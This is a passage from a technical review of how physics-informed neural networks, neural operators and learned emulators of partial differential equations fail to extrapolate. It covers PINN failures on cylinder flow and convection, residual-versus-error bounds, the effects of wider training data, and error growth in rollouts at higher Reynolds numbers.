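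The benefit of a physics loss is largely limited to inputs similar to those sampled in training. In *Reliable extrapolation of deep neural operators informed by physics or sparse observations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained DeepONets on random input functions with a correlation length of 0.5 (roughly the distance over which a function's values stay similar), then tested them on rougher functions with a correlation length of 0.2. On a diffusion–reaction equation, the error of an ordinary DeepONet rose from 0.7% to 10.4%. The error of a DeepONet trained with a physics loss rose from 0.4% to 10.2%, so the physics loss barely reduced the error on the rougher functions. On Burgers' equation, the physics-informed DeepONet did worse on the rougher functions, with an error of 9.3% compared with 6.5% for the ordinary one.

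Ordinary DeepONets stayed accurate on functions smoother than their training inputs, but on rougher functions their error grew roughly as the square of the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions.

### Failures where training applies the equation

Sampling a wider range helps only if training can find the right solution there. Chuang and Barba tested this on the flow past a cylinder. At a Reynolds number of 40, the flow settles into a steady state, and their PINN's drag coefficient was 1.60, close to the solver's 1.63. At a Reynolds number of 200, the flow sheds vortices from alternate sides of the cylinder. Shedding began at about t = 75 in the solver's results, but the PINN's flow stayed steady even though its collocation points covered the whole period from t = 0 to 200. Its drag coefficient was 0.95 instead of 1.38.

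That first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the starting state and the boundary conditions were symmetric about the line through the cylinder's centre. The exact solution of the stated problem therefore stays symmetric and never sheds vortices. Small disturbances break the symmetry in a real flow, as rounding errors do in a solver.

The second experiment avoids this problem. Chuang and Barba gave the PINN 16 solver snapshots from t = 125 to 140, covering about three cycles of shedding, and applied the physics loss from 125 to 200. By t = 144 the network's flow had stopped producing vortices, and it then drifted back towards the steady state. So the PINN failed beyond its data but inside the range of its collocation points. Even during the data period, the lift never reached its full size. Chuang and Barba blame this partly on insufficient training, but they doubt that better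 training would have kept the vortices going. They suggest that the cause may be spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slow variations before fast ones.

Averaging the loss over time probably contributes too. Steady flow at a Reynolds number of 200 is unstable but still solves the Navier–Stokes equations exactly, so a network can violate the equations briefly after the data end and then satisfy them almost perfectly for the rest of the period.

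The one-variable equation dx/dt = μx − x³ shows that a wrong solution can have a small physics loss. With μ = 0.25 and a start at x = 0.1, the true solution rises toward 0.5. The function 0.1 e^(−t/4) has the right starting value but decays to the unstable equilibrium at zero. Its mean squared residual between t = 0 and t = 100 is 0.00005. Doubling the period would halve this mean, because the extra time adds almost nothing to the total squared residual.

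PINNs can also fail on much simpler problems. In a 2021 study summarised by Chuang and Barba, Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that PINNs for convection, reaction and reaction–diffusion worked only when the solution varied slowly. They suggested that the network could represent the right solution but that the loss was too complicated for the optimiser to find it.

The convection equation is a good example:

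∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

The solution of the convection equation is the starting profile moving at speed β. Raising β from 1 to 50 does not change the physical regime, because 50 times the speed for one unit of time is the same problem as the original speed for 50 units. A higher β is harder for a PINN because only the starting profile picks out the right solution, and training has to carry that information further. At late times, a wrong solution can have just as small a residual as the right one.

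Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, mapped such failures for PINNs, neural operators and networks that learn a rate of change. They varied both the difficulty of the problem and the number of collocation points or training examples, and found three outcomes:

| Training loss | Test error | Typical circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| low | low | easier coefficient, plenty of points or data |
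| high | high | harder coefficient, even with plenty of points |
| low | high | few points or little data |

For the convection equation with an ordinary penalty, training failed at a β of about 25. An augmented Lagrangian method, which keeps adjusting the penalty to push the residuals at the collocation points to zero, raised this limit to about 50. So did curriculum learning, which starts with low, easier values of β and increases them. At β = 30, curriculum learning was accurate with 1,000 collocation points, while the augmented Lagrangian method needed at least 5,000.

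No method was best everywhere, and none removed the third outcome. This matters for extrapolation because a physics loss over a wider range needs more collocation points and probably includes harder coefficients. Failure at a new parameter value may therefore have a cause other than poor coverage, and a low training loss doesn't rule out such a failure.

### From residual to error

One can compute the residual of any prediction without knowing the true solution, so it is tempting to use it as a measure of accuracy. For a linear equation, the two have an exact relation. Write the equation as Au = f, where A contains the derivatives, and let e = û − u be the error. Then

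Ae = Aû − f = R

The error is therefore the solution of the same equation with the residual as its forcing, plus the effect of any errors in the starting and boundary values. Its size depends on whether the equation damps or amplifies disturbances.

For du/dt = au with an exact start and a residual of at most ε, the error satisfies

|e(t)| ≤ ε (e^(at) − 1)/a

With a = −1, the error can never exceed ε. With a = 5, it can reach about 4,400 ε by t = 2, so the same small residual gives almost no assurance that the solution is accurate. A small residual is also a weak guarantee near a bifurcation, where disturbances die out slowly or start to grow.

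Training makes the residual small at the collocation points. If there are few of them, the residual can be large in between, so a fair check measures it at new points. A nonlinear equation can also have several solutions for the same boundary conditions, such as the steady and shedding flows past the cylinder. All of them have zero residual, so the physics loss doesn't determine which one the model learns.

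A prediction can have a large residual even when its error is small. If a prediction for the Poisson equation differs from the true solution only by a ripple of 0.001 sin(100x), the error is at most 0.001. But the second derivative multiplies the ripple's amplitude by 10,000, so the residual reaches 10.

Even so, the residual can be a good warning of error. In the Burgers experiment by Fesser and colleagues, the mean absolute residual was 0.008 inside the training range and 1.2 outside it. Zhu and colleagues measure the residual's usual size on familiar inputs, then flag a new input for special treatment if its residual is much larger. On the diffusion–reaction equation, the residual stayed near its usual size for inputs as smooth as the training functions or smoother, and rose sharply for rougher ones. Unlike comparing the networks in an ensemble, this check can catch an error they all share.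 However, it needs the governing equation, and it would miss a wrong prediction that still satisfied that equation.

### Minimising the residual again

If the residual at a new condition is too large, further training can reduce it there. This is the main reply to the objection that physics-informed models can't extrapolate. Zhu and colleagues take a DeepONet trained on smooth inputs and adjust its weights to minimise the residual for a single new, rough input. Alternatively, they retrain it on the original data together with a few known values of the new solution. The table gives the relative L2 errors.

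| | Diffusion–reaction | Burgers | Advection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepONet, familiar inputs | 0.74% | 2.21% | 1.30% |
| DeepONet, rougher inputs | 10.4% | 6.53% | 8.75% |
| After minimising the residual | 0.32% | 1.42% | 0.93% |
| After adding 100 known values | 1.83% | 3.44% | 3.16% |
| New PINN, trained from scratch | 0.49% | 2.79% | 1.67% |

Minimising the residual made the DeepONet more accurate on the rough inputs than it had been on familiar ones. But a PINN with random starting weights came fairly close to the same accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues say that their method works like a PINN. The adjusted network is fitted to one case, so the next unfamiliar input needs another round of optimisation.

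A further result suggests that the original DeepONet needed new shapes, not just new mixtures of the ones it had. For Burgers' equation, adjusting only the branch network, which mixes the shapes, reduced the error from 6.53% to 6.32%, while adjusting only the trunk network, which supplies them, reduced it to 1.42%.

Comparing an adjusted network with a PINN trained from a random start helps show how much of the original training survives. For the advection equation, Zhu and colleagues tested increasingly rough inputs. At a correlation length of 0.2, the adjusted network's error was a little over half that of the new PINN. At 0.05, the errors were 3.2% and 3.6%, respectively. So the further the new case was from the training data, the closer the correction came to solving the equation from scratch.

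The physics-informed neural operator uses the same approach, and the published times show how long it takes. All four rows are for the chaotic flow at a Reynolds number of 500, over half a unit of time.

| Starting point | Error | Time to solve one case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PINN, random weights | 18.7% | 4,577 s |
| Neural operator, random weights | 0.9% | 608 s |
| Neural operator, trained on 400 solver runs | 0.9% | 536 s |
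| Neural operator, trained on 400 solver runs and 160,000 cases without data | 0.9% | 473 s |

Most of the improvement over the PINN comes from the operator's design, since an operator started from random weights reached the same error. The earlier training cut the time by 22%. *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* also describes moving a trained operator from one Reynolds number to another, between 100 and 500, by minimising the residual again. The paper takes this as evidence that the operator had learned dynamics common to all of them. Successful transfer alone doesn't show this, because an operator started from random weights can also succeed at 500, at least over a short period. The evidence would have to be a large saving in time or a case where the trained operator succeeds and one started from random weights fails.

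The paper does report a case of the second kind, though not at a new Reynolds number. For a flow that develops over 50 units of time, minimising the residual from random weights left an error above 50%. An operator trained on 4,800 solver runs had an error of 2.9%, and further optimisation lowered it to 1.8%. The earlier training clearly helped in a way that the residual alone could not, probably by starting the search near the right solution. Transfer between parameter values can help physics-informed DeepONets in a similar way, and Williams, Howard and Qadeer (2026) report that it reduced error significantly.

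Computing time is still a serious objection. A single evaluation of the operator is about 400 times as fast as a conventional solver, but several minutes of optimisation for each new case can easily cancel that speedup. Solving with a PINN from the start can be even slower. In the cylinder study, the PINNs took 28 to 33.5 hours on a modern graphics processor and got the wrong flow, while the solver took 1.7 hours on a graphics processor five generations older. A surrogate that needs its own optimisation for every new condition is working as a solver, so it should be compared with other solvers.

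Correcting with known values avoids some of these problems. It doesn't require the equation, and the values can show which of several possible solutions the system is in. On a Poisson problem in a triangle with a narrow notch, Zhu and colleagues found that neither a new PINN nor minimising the residual gave good accuracy, but correcting with 100 known values cut the DeepONet's error from 14.8% to 1.6%. In a cavity with a moving lid and a sloping floor, 100 values reduced the error to around 1% for slopes steeper than any in training. When the values lay along two lines, which is more realistic for an experiment than random positions, the error was still under 5%.

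The original training helps most when few values are known. For Burgers' equation with 100 known values, fitting a smooth surface through the values alone gave an error of 18.6%, compared with 3.4% for the corrected DeepONet. For the simpler diffusion–reaction equation with 200 values, the surface fit did better, with an error of 0.6% against 1.3%. Sensors on a real machine can supply a hundred such values, but a solver would have to compute the whole field to supply them.

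## How wider training data affect generalisation

One can train a surrogate on more conditions instead of correcting it at each new one. For the pipe, this could mean adding simulations in the same range of Reynolds numbers, at higher Reynolds numbers, or of other equations, such as heat conduction. If a model learns the governing law from the wider data, its accuracy should also improve at conditions that the new data don't cover, but if the data just enlarge the region of interpolation, it should improve only within that region.

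### More examples of the same conditions

The broadest test of adding similar examples comes from materials science. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, in place of quantum-mechanical calculations. They used three databases, ranging from 76,000 to about a million entries. In each of more than 700 tests, they removed one group from the training data and tested the model on that group. A group might be every compound containing magnesium, or every crystal with a certain symmetry.

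Most of these tests turned out to be easy, although researchers usually call them "out-of-distribution". On one database, the graph neural network ALIGNN scored an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements. (R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always predicts the average.) XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, passed the same threshold for 68%. The failures were mostly nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

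To explain this, Li, Rubungo and colleagues compressed the trained models' internal representation of each material to two dimensions. They then used a kernel-density estimate, as Bao and colleagues did for the heated cavity, to see which test materials had training materials nearby.

| Left out of training | Share of test materials close to training data |
| --- | --- |
| Compounds with an element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
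| Compounds of five or more elements | 92% |
| Compounds of magnesium | 76% |
| Compounds of hydrogen | 13% |
| Compounds of oxygen | 13% |

For the oxygen compounds, R² was above 0.9 for the covered 13% and close to 0 for the rest. An earlier study presented success on compounds of five or more elements as an ability that emerges in large models, but 92% of those compounds were covered, so the success is mostly interpolation. The symmetry tests have a similar flaw. Removing every cubic crystal still leaves near-copies in the training data, because slightly stretching a cubic crystal changes its symmetry class but hardly changes its structure.

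Whether an element counts as new depends on how the model represents it. ALIGNN and the tree methods use properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, which place a missing element among its neighbours. LLM-Prop, a language model that treats each element as a separate symbol, did worst in most of the missing-element tests despite good scores on random splits.

Adding training data steadily reduced the error for compounds of five or more elements but increased it for hydrogen compounds, where going from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free materials made the error five times as large. The model trained on 1% of the data had errors centred on zero, while the one trained on all of it systematically overestimated the energies. Longer training could also increase the error. When fluorine compounds were left out of the training data, XGBoost's error on them fell for the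 first 20 rounds and then rose, while its error on familiar compounds kept falling. A likely reason is that the models learned the patterns of the other compounds more and more exactly, and those patterns don't hold for hydrogen or fluorine. Li, Rubungo and colleagues leave the root cause to later work.

### More parameter values

Accuracy falls off at very different rates as conditions move away from the training data. In *One Operator to Rule Them All?*, Shikhman (2026) trained a Fourier neural operator on the Poisson equation in a square, with prescribed values of the solution on two edges and prescribed slopes on the other two. The network took these boundary functions as inputs, and in training they were random smooth curves with no shift in their mean. The relative L2 error was 7.8% on new curves of the same kind, but 48.9% when the values had a mean shift of 0.6 and the slopes were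 also somewhat larger and shifted. A network trained on the shifted curves had errors of 10.2% on shifted curves and 60.1% on the original kind.

Shikhman then shifted the prescribed values by 0.25, 0.5 and 1 in each direction. The error grew smoothly with the size of the shift, and about equally in both directions. It also grew steadily as the curves gained finer detail, from 6 Fourier components to 12. Shikhman argues that training does not constrain a network's response to boundary conditions outside the training distribution. This is true of the training objective, but the smooth growth in error suggests that the network itself limits how quickly its predictions worsen just outside that distribution.

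Under the governing law, raising the prescribed values by δ, with the slopes unchanged, raises the exact solution by δ everywhere. A network that had learned the law would need no new data to handle this shift. The projection theorem for linear models explains how a network can still miss the shift if the training curves contain no constant part.

The exact percentages call for some caution because Shikhman used only one random seed and trained and tested the network on solutions that had not converged. The reference solutions came from 220 steps of Jacobi iteration for training and 320 for testing. On a 64 × 64 grid, either number removes less than a tenth of the slowest-decaying part of the error. The unconverged solutions are still linear in the boundary values, so the comparison between boundary conditions remains meaningful.

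Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested interpolation in *Hypernetwork-Parameterized Spatially Adaptive Neural Operators for PDE Learning*. They trained their model, SANO, on the Allen–Cahn equation with diffusion coefficients of 0.0005 and 0.002, and tested it at 0.001. SANO's relative L2 error was 2.0%, compared with 4.9% for a Fourier neural operator and 40% for a DeepONet. But its root-mean-square error was 0.0186, about seven times the 0.0026 it reached when trained directly at 0.001.

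Zhang and colleagues describe SANO as taking the current state and the position as inputs, but not the diffusion coefficient. If two training runs pass through the same state with different coefficients, the prediction that minimises the squared error is the average of the two outcomes. Over a short time step, the effect of diffusion is proportional to its coefficient, so this average corresponds to a coefficient of 0.00125. That is close to the tested value, so a model that couldn't distinguish the two cases would still do fairly well, and a test at 0.0006 would be more informative. Later in a run, the model might be able to distinguish them, because stronger diffusion makes the boundaries between phases thicker.

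The model in Li, Sun and Wang (2026), *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems*, takes the physical parameters and boundary conditions as inputs. One test used the advection equation, which is the convection equation with a velocity that varies from place to place. Boundary values and fluxes were between −10 and 10 in training, and between 10 and 15 in magnitude in the test. The norm of the test velocity field (a measure of its overall strength) was also either below or above the training range. The mean squared error, divided by the variance of the true field, was 0.083, compared with 0.080 under conditions like those in training.

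This test is easier than it sounds. As with the convection equation, a faster flow is equivalent to the same problem over a longer time, if the boundary values don't change with time. The norm also adds up the whole field, so a field whose norm is higher than any in the training data can still consist mostly of local speeds that occur there. Weaker fields are easier still because they produce less change. The boundary shift is more serious, but boundary values further from those in the interior probably also increase the variance by which the error is divided, which lowers the reported error. The five other models in the comparison also performed well, with errors only 7% to 51% higher than under familiar conditions.

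The advection errors in the table are square roots of the published figures, so that they are the same kind of measure as the other errors. Error sizes can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Position relative to the training range | Error, familiar conditions | Error, new conditions | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisson, shifted boundary functions | outside | 0.078 | 0.489 | 6.3 |
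| Allen–Cahn, diffusion coefficient | between two training values | 0.0026 | 0.0186 | 7.2 |
| Advection, velocity norm and boundary values | outside | 0.28 | 0.29 | 1.02 |

Error increased by the largest factor in the interpolation test and hardly at all in one of the extrapolation tests. However, SANO was still fairly accurate at the new coefficient, while the advection model was inaccurate from the start and so had less accuracy to lose.

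Li, Sun and Wang also report a much larger shift in their ordinary parameter tests. For Burgers' equation, the training viscosities ran from 0.0005 to 0.05 and the test viscosities from 0.01 to 1, so about 96% of the test values were above the training range, by a factor of up to 20. The error was only 0.0028 on the same variance-based measure. Higher viscosity smooths the flow, so extrapolation in this direction leads to simpler solutions.

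Lower viscosity makes the fronts steeper, and the evidence on extrapolating to lower viscosity covers only a small step. In *Neural-POD*, Mou, Lu and Lin (2026) trained networks to produce, for a given viscosity, the few basic shapes that best describe a set of solutions. The training viscosities ranged from 0.005 to 0.01, and the test viscosity was 0.004. The first three shapes stayed close to those computed from simulations at that viscosity. But front thickness is roughly proportional to viscosity, so the fronts were only about a fifth thinner than the thinnest in training. Mou and colleagues claim success only for modest shifts.

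Good accuracy across a wide range doesn't show that a model has found a single law that holds throughout it. Each layer of the generalized neural operator uses one of several kernels, which combine information from different places in the flow, and the physical parameter determines which one. On Navier–Stokes flows with Reynolds numbers from 500 to 1,000, the variance-based error was 0.037 with one kernel and 0.00006 with two. Li, Sun and Wang explain that a single kernel has to compromise between different kinds of behaviour. Because the error falls about 600-fold when the model can split the range in two, the model seems closer to a pair of interpolators than to a single governing equation.

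### Transfer between simulations

If a model represents one law, correcting its error on one flow should usually improve its predictions for others. Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, looked for this effect with influence functions. Statisticians developed these to estimate how much a single data point affects a fitted model. For two examples A and B, the calculation goes like this:

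1. Compute g_A and g_B, the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's weights.
2. Find the small weight change δ that reduces A's error while changing the network's outputs as little as possible. It minimises g_A·δ + ½ δᵀKδ, where K measures how strongly each weight change affects the outputs, so δ = −K⁻¹g_A.
3. Estimate the resulting change in B's error, which is g_B·δ = −g_Bᵀ K⁻¹ g_A.

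A large negative result means that a correction for A would also help B, while a result near zero means that it would not affect B. Amarel and colleagues applied the calculation to pairs of held-out test examples, so it shows which kinds of flow share a correction but doesn't trace a prediction back to particular training runs.

In one study, researchers trained two step-by-step emulators, a U-Net (a convolutional network that works at several scales) and a vision transformer, on two-dimensional compressible flow without viscosity. The data included 6,500 simulations from each of three classes of initial condition. All three classes have the same governing equation and start from regions of gas in different states, but the boundaries between the regions have a different shape in each class.

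Classes had almost no influence on each other. Within a class, influence faded as the states became less alike, and it faded quickly as the time between them grew, although the rule for advancing the flow is the same at every moment. The pattern was similar for both networks, for errors in the conservation of mass and energy, and for a second set of viscous flows. Amarel and colleagues conclude that the networks learned separate rules for different times and classes instead of one governing law.

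The measurements don't establish much, because in the linear model of the Poisson equation, orthogonal forcings have no influence on each other even after the model has learned the operator exactly.

The definition of influence may also exaggerate the separation, because step 2 computes a correction that disturbs other predictions as little as possible. The networks had about 5 million and 13 million weights, more than the roughly 3.1 million output values in each batch, so a network may be able to correct its prediction for one flow while barely changing the others. The extent to which it can do this depends on the regularisation in the calculation.

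A more direct experiment would be to train one emulator on all three classes and another on only two, then compare their predictions on each class. If the influence of training data is as local as Amarel and colleagues found, adding the third class would improve predictions for that class but do little for the other two.

### Training on many equations

Some researchers hope that training on many equations will produce a general physics model, much as training on varied text produced general language models. Earlier work, including that of Subramanian and colleagues (2023) and the Poseidon model (2024), relied on fine-tuning (further training) to adapt to a new system. In *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2025) tried to do this without fine-tuning.

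Wiesner and colleagues' model, GPhyT, is a transformer trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulations from seven data sets, including shear flow, shock waves, convection, flow around obstacles, and two fluids moving through a porous material. It receives four successive snapshots, but not the equation that governs them, and predicts the rate of change, which a simple numerical step turns into the next snapshot. The researchers also varied the time between snapshots and rescaled each data set separately, so that the model had to infer speeds and sizes from the snapshots.

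In the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = α∇²u, two snapshots of the temperature u are enough in principle to infer the diffusivity α. Together they give an estimate of ∂u/∂t, either one gives ∇²u, and the ratio is α. This method fails if the temperature has stopped changing, because ∂u/∂t and ∇²u are then both zero.

On familiar systems, GPhyT's error after one step was about a seventh of the next-best model's. Wiesner and colleagues then tested it without fine-tuning on flows with new boundary conditions and on two new systems: supersonic flow around an obstacle, and a turbulent layer between hot and cold gas that loses heat by radiation. Over 24 steps, it was the only model whose overall normalised error on the new cases stayed below 1, the error from predicting the field's average everywhere. From the first step, its error was much higher on the two new systems than on familiar ones.

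Wiesner and colleagues call this "emergent generalization". Beating the average is a weak test, though, and they accept that no model they tested could replace a numerical solver. The new systems also partly resembled the training data, which included shock waves and flow around obstacles, though in separate data sets, and shear flows that cover some of the mixing in the gas layer. Radiative cooling is the clearest case of physics missing from the training data. Reporting the error separately for regions with strong and weak cooling would show whether the model had inferred anything about it. Fine-tuning would probably improve the results, as Wiesner and colleagues expect, but it would also add the new systems to the training data.

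Li, Sun and Wang object to making the model infer the physics at all. The same initial temperatures evolve differently in copper and in an insulator, so no function of the initial state alone can predict both correctly. The model may be able to infer the material from earlier snapshots, but not a boundary temperature that someone will change later.

In one study's tests with varying parameters and boundary conditions, transformers that had to infer the physics did badly on the heat equation, with a variance-based error of 26 given two snapshots and 2.1 given ten, compared with 0.36 for the model that received the conditions directly. On the advection equation, removing the part that supplies boundary information raised the error of the study's own model from 0.08 to 0.34. The transformers were much smaller than a model like GPhyT would need to be and were each trained on only one equation,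 so the results don't rule out inference at a larger scale. But an engineer who already knows the viscosity and the boundary conditions has little reason to make a model infer them.

### Choosing which simulations to run

Training on a wider range of conditions can reduce accuracy within that range. For the heat equation, the error of Li, Sun and Wang's model was 0.004 when only the diffusivity varied, 0.078 when only the boundary conditions varied, and 0.36 when both did. Someone who needs a surrogate for one kind of boundary may do better with a narrow training set.

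Wide coverage also takes a lot of computing time. The training set for the combined advection test had 500 velocity fields, 15 boundary set-ups for each field and 10 runs for each set-up, or 75,000 simulations. The trained model was about four times as fast as a solver with a grid coarse enough to match its accuracy, so each prediction saves three quarters of a coarse solver run. It therefore takes at least 100,000 predictions to save as much computing time as the training simulations used, not counting the time spent training the model. For the heat equation, where the model was about twice as fast, it takes about 150,000.

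Choosing the right variables can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed. For steady flow far from the entrance of a smooth pipe, ten values each of speed, diameter and viscosity would require 1,000 simulations, but ten well-chosen Reynolds numbers could cover the same range if enough of them lie on each side of the transition to turbulence.

A uniform grid of parameter values is still wasteful if some values are harder than others. On the Navier–Stokes flows, one of the models Li, Sun and Wang tested had an error of about 0.4 at the lowest Reynolds numbers and almost none at the highest, all within the training range. An average over the range would hide this difference. It makes sense to start with a small set of simulations, measure the error in each part of the range, and run the next ones where it is largest. Their training method similarly gives more weight to the parameter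 groups with the largest errors.

That procedure can't find conditions that nobody has simulated. A coarse simulation that needs little compute can show which local conditions occur in the intended case, and the next compute-intensive runs can target those missing from the training data. Some of those runs should be held out of training in complete groups, such as all flows with one type of boundary. If adding a new group to the training data improves accuracy on a different, held-out group, the model has learned something that transfers between them.

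## How errors grow when a model steps forward in a new regime

A step-by-step emulator can be accurate for one step and useless after fifty, because each prediction becomes the next input. Let F be the true update over one time step and F̂ the trained one. If the true state is x and the predicted state is x̂, the error after the next step is

F̂(x̂) − F(x) = [F̂(x̂) − F(x̂)] + [F(x̂) − F(x)]

The left bracket is the error the model adds in this step, and the right bracket is the error carried over from earlier steps, after the governing equation has enlarged or shrunk it.

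Suppose that each step multiplies the inherited error by a and adds a new error ε. After n steps the total is

ε (aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

If each step adds an error of ε = 0.001 and multiplies the existing error by a = 0.9, the total error never exceeds 0.01. With a = 1.1, it reaches 1.16 after 50 steps. In practice ε also grows. The model is usually trained only on true states, and the predicted state x̂ differs slightly from all of them, so the next step is a little less accurate and moves the state further away, which is called drift.

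An emulator can go wrong like this even if the equation doesn't amplify errors. The convection equation, for example, only carries an error along. Köhler reports that an emulator of this equation trained on single steps had an error of 0.001 after one step, 0.011 after ten and 0.95 after fifty. Fifty errors of 0.001 would add up to 0.05, so the network itself caused most of the growth. A version trained on ten-step rollouts had a larger error after one step, 0.005, but only 0.088 after fifty.

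Errors can grow much more slowly under familiar conditions. *Learned Surrogates of Three-Dimensional Magnetohydrodynamic Turbulence* (2026) covers electrically conducting fluids in a magnetic field. At a Reynolds number (Re) of 1,000, the velocity error of a U-Net was 0.4% after one step and 4.8% after 25, about half the 10% that would result from adding 0.4% at each step. Viscosity probably helped by damping errors carried over from earlier steps.

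That damping can also hide a bad model. In *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a numerical solver from the predicted states of a two-dimensional turbulent flow to separate the new error added at each step from the error inherited from earlier steps. A Fourier neural operator had the lowest total error of their models over the first 100 steps, partly because the true dynamics kept shrinking its errors. Some of its rollouts blew up after step 140, in the worst case 50 of 256 from nearly identical starting states. Between steps 60 and 100, those 50 had almost the same total error as the others, but their new error per step was consistently higher.

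### Finer structure at higher Reynolds numbers

A higher Reynolds number means weaker viscosity, which lets smaller eddies survive. Duraisamy (2026) points out in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* that the size ratio between the largest and smallest eddies in three-dimensional turbulence grows as Re^(3/4), so raising Re tenfold makes the smallest eddies about 5.6 times smaller. In two-dimensional turbulence, the exponent is 1/2 and the factor is about 3.2.

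A ripple with ten wavelengths across a box of side 1 has wavenumber k = 20π. Viscosity ν alone multiplies its height by e^(−νk²) per unit of time. At ν = 10⁻³ the ripple loses 98% of its height in one unit of time, but at 10⁻⁴ it loses only 33%. A model trained at the higher viscosity has correctly learned to erase such ripples, and it will probably erase them at the lower viscosity too. Its next input is then too smooth, and errors in the small eddies gradually affect the large ones. This failure doesn't require a bifurcation, unlike the failures in the small systems described earlier.

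Extrapolating to lower Reynolds numbers seems easier than extrapolating to higher ones. The network in *Predicting subsurface turbulence statistics from free-surface observations across flow regimes* (2026) generalised well from higher to lower Reynolds numbers, perhaps because a high-Reynolds-number flow contains large eddies as well as small ones. But engineers usually need to extrapolate to higher Reynolds numbers, because fully resolved simulations are practical only at low or moderate ones.

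Even with high-Reynolds-number training data, spectral bias makes fine detail slow to learn. Duraisamy trained a network on a sum of four equally strong sine waves. The finest wave had 15 times the frequency of the coarsest and took 158 times as many training iterations to learn.

The grid can also be too coarse for the new regime. In the two-dimensional flows of *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026), resolving a Reynolds number 15 times as high takes 16 times the spatial resolution, so on an unchanged grid some of the new structure is smaller than a cell. *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics* (2026) notes that some learned turbulence models have transferred to new Reynolds numbers, but only where the cells stayed about the same size relative to the flow's small scales. Although those tests extrapolated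 in the overall Reynolds number, they were closer to interpolation in the local physics.

### Training at Re 1,000 and testing at Re 10,000

Shi (2026), in *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, compared several methods on a benchmark that Li and colleagues introduced with their Fourier neural operator. The benchmark uses simulations of a two-dimensional flow in a periodic box, driven by a fixed force, on a 64 × 64 grid. The training data were 4,000 simulations at a viscosity of 10⁻³, and the test data were 500 simulations at 10⁻⁴. These viscosities correspond to nominal Reynolds numbers of 1,000 and 10,000, which Shi derives from the viscosity alone, assuming a fixed typical speed. The trained predictors received ten true frames and then predicted the next ten, one at a time.

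Shi also tested methods that look up old simulations instead of learning an update. The best of them works like this:

1. Compress the current state to 64 numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input from a short code.
2. Find the most similar of 156,000 stored states, all from Re 1,000.
3. Add the change that followed the stored state to the current state.
4. Follow the same stored simulation for two more steps, then search again.

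A simpler method finds the nearest stored frame by comparing uncompressed fields, then copies the frame that followed it. The persistence baseline assumes that nothing changes. The table gives relative L2 errors averaged over the ten predicted steps at the two higher Reynolds numbers.

| Method | Re 1,000 (familiar) | Re 10,000 | Re 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistence | – | 61.1% | 64.9% |
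| Fourier neural operator | 1.1% | 46.7% | 63.1% |
| Copying from the nearest stored state | – | 41.0% | – |
| Autoencoder retrieval | – | 38.3% | 65.7% |
| U-Net | 3.0% | 34.7% | 58.9% |

The Fourier neural operator was more accurate than the U-Net at Re 1,000 but much worse at Re 10,000, where even copying old frames beat it. The new flow isn't impossible for this type of network, since Li and colleagues reported an error of 8% after training at a viscosity of 10⁻⁴. (Their network predicted the whole period at once, so the comparison is rough.)

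Training the U-Net for 50 passes through the data instead of 10 reduced its error at Re 1,000 from 3.3% to 1.5%. The error at Re 10,000 was 33.9% both times. Shi checked this with only one random seed, but the result is a clear reason not to choose a model by its in-range score.

Better training might not help, because the models don't receive the viscosity as an input and it had the same value in all the training data. Even a perfect emulator of the flow at Re 1,000 would apply the wrong viscosity at Re 10,000. In principle a network could infer the viscosity from its ten input frames, but this training would not reward it for doing so.

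The experiment therefore lacks an important baseline, a numerical solver started from the new states but run with the old viscosity. If that solver's error were around 30%, the U-Net would be close to the best that a faithful copy of the training dynamics could do. If it were 10%, most of the U-Net's error would come from its handling of unfamiliar states.

### Matching on the true state

Shi measured the effect of drift on autoencoder retrieval with an "oracle" test, in which each search looked for stored states similar to the true current state instead of the predicted one. This reduced the error from 38.3% to 26.5%, and Shi attributes the difference of about 12 percentage points to drift.

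Shi also measured the cosine between the borrowed change and the true one, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. With the true state, the cosine stayed at about 0.84 for all ten steps. In an ordinary rollout, it started at the same value but fell to −0.07 by step ten, so the borrowed changes were useless by then.

Shi concludes that the directions of change at Re 1,000 remain transferable to Re 10,000. That conclusion is somewhat generous, because a change with a cosine of 0.84 is wrong by 54% of the true change's size, even after ideal rescaling. The borrowed changes were also too small, averaging 41% of the true size. Doubling them in the oracle test reduced the error to 24.3%, and giving each one the correct size reduced it to 23.3%. The remaining error comes from differences between the two flows and from imperfect matches.

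The oracle test probably overstates what better control of drift could achieve, because it repeatedly gives the method information about the answer. The test also applies only to retrieval. Substituting the true state in the same way for a U-Net would turn the rollout into a series of one-step predictions, which would be a useful but separate test.

When the search compared the last ten predicted frames instead of one, the error rose to 43.3%. With ten true frames it fell to 22.8%, so past states do contain useful information. In a rollout, however, they soon include the model's own errors.

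Shi attributes the methods' ranking to how they represent a flow, with local, multi-scale representations doing better than global ones. The evidence for this is weak. The U-Net had 7.8 million weights and trained for 10 passes, while the Fourier neural operator had 466,000 weights and trained for up to 300. Changing the U-Net's batch size and regularisation reduced its error from 37.1% to 33.9%, almost as much as its lead over retrieval. When retrieval copied frames, a global linear compression did slightly better than the raw fields (40.7% error against 41.0%), but the raw fields did better when it borrowed changes.

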